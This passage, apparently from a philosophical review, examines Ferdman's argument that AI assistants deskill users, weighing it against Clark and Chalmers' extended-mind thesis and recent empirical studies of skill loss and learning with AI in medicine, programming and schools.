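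The comparison with habit seems strained. This user initiated a good deal herself, since she decided that she wanted a partner, asked for help and took part in the revisions. Ferdman also uses the scheduling app Sunsama to illustrate how people become plan-followers, but the review she quotes describes an app that prompts users each morning to set priorities and connect their tasks to the week's goals. The app then fits the tasks into the calendar, so it does much of the coordinating but leaves users to settle much of what they will do. People also often follow plans that come from doctors or friends, and few would say they do so out of habit.

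Ferdman has a better answer about friends. Asking a friend for advice is part of the friendship, because it helps the two people get to know and trust each other. A good human mentor also knows when to stop helping, whereas an assistant is always available and keeps offering more. If so, the danger is that users never outgrow the assistant, and it matters much less who wrote any particular plan.

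Ferdman considers much of this use harmless. She does not object to people arranging a day's schedule with an assistant or trying out their life goals on it. Even someone who hands over her planning is not harmed if she develops the same capacities in other activities. Ferdman is concerned about a single system that acts as companion, moral adviser, life coach and butler, and about users who stop making even small decisions. Such decisions, like how to fill a free hour between meetings, are practice for large ones. She describes this as a risk of over-reliance and does not estimate how many people rely on an assistant so heavily.

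Ferdman and her co-authors apply the same approach to AI companions in *Empathetic Large Language Models, the social capacities and human flourishing*, which the philosophy journal *Inquiry* published online in June 2025. They make a stronger prediction there, that companions as people now use them are "likely to impoverish" users' social capacities, and add that their spread could isolate people from possible real friends. They would prefer models that let people practise social interactions for use elsewhere.

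### Assistants that people outgrow

Ferdman wants designers to build surprise into assistants. She compares existing recommender systems, which base suggestions on a user's past choices, to vending machines because they deliver something predictable with little effort. A system more like a toolbox would sometimes offer unfamiliar or uncomfortable suggestions and leave the user to investigate them. Investigating takes patience and effort, so it exercises the will, and small surprises may prepare people for larger ones.

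She would also like assistants to guide people towards independence. An assistant could explain at the start that it is there for practice, limit session length, give tips that people can use away from the screen and encourage them to talk to others. Companies would have to stop marketing it as a helper that can do everything.

Users can already ask a chatbot to surprise them or to help them depend on it less, but Ferdman argues that few ordinary people will, especially if they grew up with such tools and never learned to plan without them. She also doubts that a model trained to satisfy its users would keep surprising them for long, even if they asked it to.

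Guiding users towards independence follows more naturally from her argument than surprising them does, because a user who waits for a surprising suggestion has not learned to start anything herself. Both ideas also face a commercial obstacle, since a company that earns money when people use its product has little reason to help them outgrow it. Ferdman recognises that institutions and governance matter as well as design. In the abstract of a talk, *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, she calls for a political morality that "regulates against" capacity-hostile AI environments. She does not specify, there or in the paper, what a regulation would require.

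### Who has to act

Ferdman's criticism of Vallor's virtue of self-control makes the two sound further apart than they are. In her paper on moral deskilling, Vallor already blamed market and cultural forces and raised the possibility of active intervention. Virtue ethics has also never relied on individual willpower alone, since Aristotle thought, as Ferdman points out, that people need a well-ordered city to flourish.

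They still differ about where to start. Vallor emphasises the character of those who make and govern technology, and Ferdman emphasises the surroundings that form character. Each approach seems to need the other. If a society has stopped valuing critical thinking, people still have to press for the libraries and the better-designed assistants, and they must have kept their own capacities despite their surroundings. Ferdman does not explain where such people would come from.

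*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Vallor to offer an answer centred more on the individual. It considers decision-makers who always delegate the same narrow task first, because this frees the most judgement for harder matters, and so lose that skill. Its authors know of no sure remedy, but think a focus on virtue and self-reflection may help by getting people to consider how their own capacities are declining. Ferdman could reply that an employee cannot redesign her employer's system by reflecting on it, and that someone who never fully developed a capacity may not notice its decline. Both replies are fair, although an institution is unlikely to act until somebody inside it notices the problem.

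Ferdman draws support from Tollon's *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics* (2024). Situationists hold that people's circumstances often explain their behaviour better than their character does. Tollon concludes that any theory of living well has to take context into account, and that designers who pay attention to context can build systems that promote flourishing. This helps Ferdman's case about social media, where she thinks a platform's design explains users' behaviour better than their dispositions do. But a very strong situationism would also count against her. She hopes that people who practise planning with an assistant will plan well without it, which requires them to keep some of what they learn when the situation changes.

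Ferdman does not discuss Carr in either of her main papers, but she explains, without assuming that people are lazy or confused, why they hand over their work. Morozov found such an explanation missing in Carr. Ferdman and Carr both want software that leaves people something difficult to do, but she puts the obligation on designers and society, while he mostly appeals to individuals.

### Society's part in the definition

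Ferdman says that to be skilled in a capacity, a person must have agential control, must have gained it through embodied practice with others and must exercise the capacity competently, and there must also be "societal shared valuing of the capacities". The last condition is surprising because, taken literally, it means that a brilliant critic in a society that despises criticism is not fully skilled at thinking. It would also make part of the structural conclusion true by definition, because if society stopped valuing a capacity, that would count as deskilling even if nobody's abilities had changed.

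Ferdman does not consider this objection, but she could drop the condition and keep most of her argument. Shared valuing may help people become skilled without being part of the skill itself, and most of her remarks about mentors fit that reading. Her claim would then be empirical, and evidence could count against it. Chess players still study for years although computers have long been able to beat them, and the respect of other players seems to be enough to keep them going. A fairly small community might sustain essay-writing in the same way.

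### Encouraging people to live well

Ferdman wants environments to encourage valuable activities as well as permit them, because people may never take up an activity that is merely available. Somebody has to decide which activities deserve encouragement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes perfectionism as an account of a good life from perfectionism as an approach to politics. Someone could agree with Ferdman about what makes a life go well and still think that governments should stay neutral about how people live. Critics usually object that a government that isn't neutral is paternalistic, because it overrides adults' judgement for their own good.

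Ferdman does not answer this complaint in her 2025 paper. In a note to her 2023 paper, she refers readers to her 2019 article for how to respect someone's choice not to develop a capacity. Her 2019 proposal is fairly mild. Under it, a society would offer many kinds of experience and not reserve the best of them for the rich, which would give people more to choose from without forcing anyone to paint or read. Libraries and public squares fit this model well, but an AI assistant that cuts an adult off after an hour fits it less well because it withholds what the user asked for in order to improve them.

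Other philosophers have defended a limited role for the state. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* responds to Gerald Gaus, who argued that the state should be neutral because political power is unavoidably coercive and coercion needs a moral justification. The paper argues that moderate perfectionism relies on an indirect form of coercion that is justifiable. A public library is presumably an example, since taxpayers have to fund it but nobody has to use it.

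Von Platz (2012), in *Negative Perfectionism*, defends the narrower principle that there is a reason against any design of society's basic structure that promotes objectively bad living. This would suit Ferdman's talk of regulating against hostile environments, and it does not ask the state to promote any favoured way of life. Her claim that an impoverished capacity is a harm and not just a missed good would also matter more, because it could determine whether there is a reason to intervene. Ferdman would still have to persuade people who are happy with their AI assistants that they are living badly.

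### People who do better online

Ferdman's emphasis on meeting in person does not suit everyone. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, she concedes that physical presence may hinder good social experiences for some people, such as those who are neurodivergent or socially anxious, and that online communication may let them exercise their social capacities. She does not repeat the concession in 2025, when she concludes that environments must encourage embodied interaction. Her remarks about the importance of gaze are also hard to apply to blind people, who recognise others as moral beings without it.

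Ferdman's theory provides a basis for a reply. Affordances differ from person to person, so an online forum could be conducive for an autistic teenager and hostile for his sister. Similarly, the features of an AI assistant that make one user passive might give more control over her life to someone with attention difficulties who loses track of the day without prompts.

This reply makes the framework fairer but harder to use. If the same product is hostile for one person and conducive for another, designers cannot classify it without knowing who will use it, and a uniform time limit will help some users and harm others. Ferdman's 2019 call for a diversity of experiences suggests a better policy of keeping many kinds of social setting available, including online ones.

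## The defence of cognitive offloading and the evidence on lost skills

Ferdman objects that a user who follows an assistant's plan has not done the planning herself. This objection depends on a distinction between a person's thinking and what her tools do for her. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that the two are often not distinct. People who defend cognitive offloading as more than a convenience usually start from this article. Ferdman does not cite Clark in either of her main papers, so any account of how she would answer him is partly inference.

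### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Players can turn a shape in their heads or press a button to turn it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose research Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that a quarter turn takes about a second in the head and about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit.

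Suppose a future player has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would accept that the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head. Under their rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head.

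Clark and Chalmers extend this argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

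Clark and Chalmers do not count every tool as part of the mind. They point to four features of Otto's use of his notebook: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts what he reads there automatically, and he wrote each entry down because he had consciously accepted it. They regard the first three features as crucial and are unsure about the fourth. In 1998 they thought that, for most people, the internet would probably lack several of these features.

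Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower, and someone might steal it. But Inga cannot use her memory while she is asleep, and nobody says she loses her beliefs overnight. If Clark and Chalmers are right, taking away a tool can be a serious matter. They suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally wrong as interfering with the person.

### Clark on generative AI

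In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clark applies these ideas to chatbots and similar systems. He holds that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and tools, and that people should assess both the threats and the promise of AI with this in mind. On this view, a tool is not new or alarming simply because it takes over some mental work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had also praised offloading for releasing people from "the limitations of our animal brains", in a passage quoted in *High-dimensional Metaverse Platforms and the Virtually Extended Self*.

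Professional Go gives this hopeful view some support. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. Players made better and more original decisions after programs stronger than any human appeared. However, Go players study with the programs and then play without them. Their improvement shows that people can learn from AI, but not that they can hand an activity over to it and stay good at that activity.

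Clark wants people to learn to judge when an AI system is reliable, rather than trust whatever system is to hand, and he wants tools that make this easier. According to New Scientist, he considers the extension of the mind neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people who depend on online services will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack makes those services unavailable. He also grants that "offloading begets offloading", at least sometimes, which is close to Ferdman's fear that lost practice leads to more lost practice.

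Tampering is another danger. In a 2019 study described in New Scientist, researchers at the University of Waterloo had volunteers store lists of words in a computer file, then secretly added a word. The volunteers seldom noticed. Otto's notebook is part of his mind partly because he accepts its contents automatically, but that would also let a forger change what he believes. The safeguards Clark now asks for are hard to reconcile with the 1998 conditions, because a chatbot becomes less like Otto's notebook the more carefully a user checks its answers.

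Someone can also accept the extended mind and still worry about AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) start from extended cognition and conclude that generative AI risks reducing students' mental activity because it is likely to substitute for that activity.

### Has the capacity been lost or moved?

If Otto and his notebook form one system, his memory has moved rather than disappeared. A defender of offloading could say the same about a writer and her chatbot, since the two together still write well. Ferdman would probably reply that an output benefits the user only if she produces it by exercising her own capacities, as a climber does on Everest and a helicopter passenger does not.

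This reply doesn't depend on where thinking happens. Inga recalls the address inside her head, but this takes almost no skill and adds very little to her flourishing. A climber who uses ropes and boots still climbs the mountain. Ferdman can accept that tools are sometimes part of a person's mind and still ask what the person contributes when she uses them.

Ferdman can use agential control as a test, and Otto passes it. He decides what to write down and when to look it up, and he chose to see the exhibition. He exercises his memory less than Inga does because of his disease, but the notebook lets him keep running his own life. A healthy person who had written everything down since childhood would be a harder case. Her memory might be poor from lack of practice, which is the worry about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus* that Ferdman recalls at the start of her 2025 paper. But this person would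 still control what she recorded and what she did with it.

An assistant that initiates plans does worse on this test. Its planning might well count as thinking under the parity principle, but it is less clear that the thinking would be the user's. In a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark describes the human organism as "the core and currently the most active element" of an extended system. The review challenges this description and suggests that the internet makes the reverse possible, with a machine at the centre extending its processing into people. A user who carries out whatever her assistant schedules is closer to that arrangement than to Otto's.

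Most people who write with a chatbot probably fall somewhere in between. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for creation that falls between work a person directs from within and processes that extend into tools. The term fits a user who rewrites half of a generated draft, whom Ferdman's framework also leaves unclassified. However, it doesn't show how much she benefits from the rewriting.

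In her 2023 paper, Ferdman says that ChatGPT may function as "harmful scaffolding", her term for a tool that undermines its user's interests. Scaffolding is an external structure that changes how much thinking a task demands, such as a calendar that saves someone from memorising dates. ChatGPT would be harmful in this way if it reduced people's motivation to be curious and creative.

The abstract of *Scaffolded Agents, for Better or Worse* raises a problem for judgements of this kind: scaffolding also shapes what people's interests are. A student who grew up with chatbots may not want to draft her own essays, so the chatbot may not seem to undermine anything she cares about. On Ferdman's theory, everyone has an interest in developing the core capacities, whether or not they want to, but this answer will persuade only people who already accept perfectionism.

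Neither side wants people to keep every skill, and Ferdman has no objection to offloading that frees people to develop their capacities in other ways. In *Should We Worry About Silicone Chip Technology De-Skilling Us?* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that many skills people use only as a means to an end are drudgery, and that, as far as well-being is concerned, people have no reason to regret handing these to machines. Ferdman correctly lists her among those who worry about declining capacities, but Fricker also thinks that advancing technology has tended to make people better off. She sees only "some cause for concern" that computer chips are now removing skills to a harmful extent.

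Fricker counts navigation among a few core skills that matter for well-being. If she is right, the driver who follows her phone all day might lose something that reading history in the evenings would not replace. But core skills are hard to distinguish from drudgery, because a hiker can enjoy the same task that a courier finds a chore.

### What researchers have measured

Until recently, there was little evidence on how far people are losing skills to AI. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a systematic review by Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), covers 22 papers, made up of interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The reviewers say that systematic evidence is lacking on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling in healthcare. Ferdman cites the review when she reports that dependence on AI diminishes doctors' diagnostic reasoning and weakens their moral judgement, which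 is a stronger claim than the review supports.

She also cites *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which measured doctors' performance at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. It compared only colonoscopies performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so if AI caused the drop, it weakened an established skill within months.

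The study was observational, however, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is still a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had lost a good deal of skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

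Randomised experiments deal with this problem better. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. They gave some an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

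Some of the AI users did well, especially those who asked the assistant to explain concepts and then solved the problems themselves. They chose to work that way, so they may have done well because they were keener to learn. The test also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the others would have caught up with more practice.

A defender of the extended mind might object to testing people without their tools. As Clark and Chalmers point out, a system performs worse when it loses an external part, just as it would if it lost part of its brain. The objection is reasonable when the tool is always available and works well. It is weaker for the Polish doctors, who had the AI for only some procedures. It also doesn't apply to a programmer whose job is to check the assistant's code, because she needs to understand the code even while the assistant is running.

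The design of the tool seems to matter a good deal. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, or with no AI. Both chatbots improved the pupils' practice scores. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the version with hints scored about the same as the no-AI group. This is some of the best evidence for Ferdman's emphasis on affordances, because similar technology had different effects depending on the kind of use its design encouraged.

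AI can also improve learning. *Measuring the Impact of Learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which teachers led sessions where pupils used an AI tutor based on Google's Gemini model. After eight weeks, maths scores had risen by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress and would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most. Google was testing its own product, and because teachers led the sessions, the result doesn't show what pupils would learn from a chatbot alone. The teachers' role fits Ferdman's view that people acquire capacities with the help of mentors.

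Other trials reported in 2026 were less encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee and found that Khan Academy's learning software produced similar small gains with and without its AI tutor, which students seldom used. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

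These researchers measured particular tasks over weeks or months, whereas Ferdman is concerned with general capacities over a lifetime. Doctors could get worse at spotting adenomas without getting worse at acquiring knowledge in general. They might also recover the skill after a month of unaided work. In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) studied something closer to a general capacity, surveying 666 people in Britain and finding that heavier users of AI scored lower on critical thinking. But people who already find critical thinking difficult may use AI more, so the survey can't show whether AI use caused the lower scores.

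A proper test of Ferdman's thesis would follow people for years, measure abilities they had not used AI for, and record what they did with the time they saved. The experiments so far support an early step in her argument, that people often learn less about a task when AI does it for them. The Turkish and Sierra Leonean results suggest that the effect depends heavily on how people use the AI. Even a lifelong study could not settle whether an impoverished capacity is bad for someone who doesn't miss it.

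### Directing AI as a skill

People may also gain new skills from working with AI. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe "orchestration expertise", the ability to direct AI systems, judge work one may be unable to produce oneself, and take responsibility for the result. In their main example, a restaurant chain gave an accountant they call Maya three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data program she had never used.

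At first Maya pasted in code from ChatGPT, and nothing worked. She made progress when she started asking it what steps to take, and she checked its results against her own Excel reports. She noticed, for instance, when it gave her figures for the whole financial year instead of the particular days she had asked for. She also joined a WhatsApp group of people with similar problems, where a financial controller in Mexico City showed her how he organised his data.

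Maya does well by Ferdman's standards, because she directs the work, persists when it is difficult and learns from other people. Ferdman would not have to add directing AI to her list of capacities, because Maya is exercising two that are already on it, the capacity to know and the will. In a footnote to her 2023 paper, Ferdman considers whether technology might give people entirely new capacities. She thinks these would arguably not contribute to flourishing on the standard version of perfectionism, because they are not part of human nature.

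But Maya could catch ChatGPT's errors because she already had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting. Rousse and Scapini ask how newcomers will acquire that kind of judgement. Bainbridge had the same worry about the operators who would succeed those who had run the plant by hand. Rousse and Scapini cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues indicating that generative AI has reduced employment most steeply at the entry level, though they note that economists still dispute the explanation.

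Rousse and Scapini propose "AI-calibrated apprenticeship". A novice accountant would do some reconciliations by hand, compare the AI's output with known examples and work out why the AI had failed. A human mentor would explain what was good or bad about each result. Employers would have to protect junior posts for this training.

The proposal is sensible, but a single success story from one author's consulting work can't show how often people learn as Maya did. Learning this way may also become harder as AI improves. Maya developed her judgement partly by catching mistakes, and a novice whose assistant seldom makes any will get little practice, though she will still have to answer for the rare serious one. Rousse and Scapini suggest that organisations keep shared libraries of AI failures, which could let accountants practise handling rare errors, as simulators let pilots practise handling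 rare emergencies. But employers would have to pay for training that makes no difference on most working days, and Carr gives reasons to doubt that many will.
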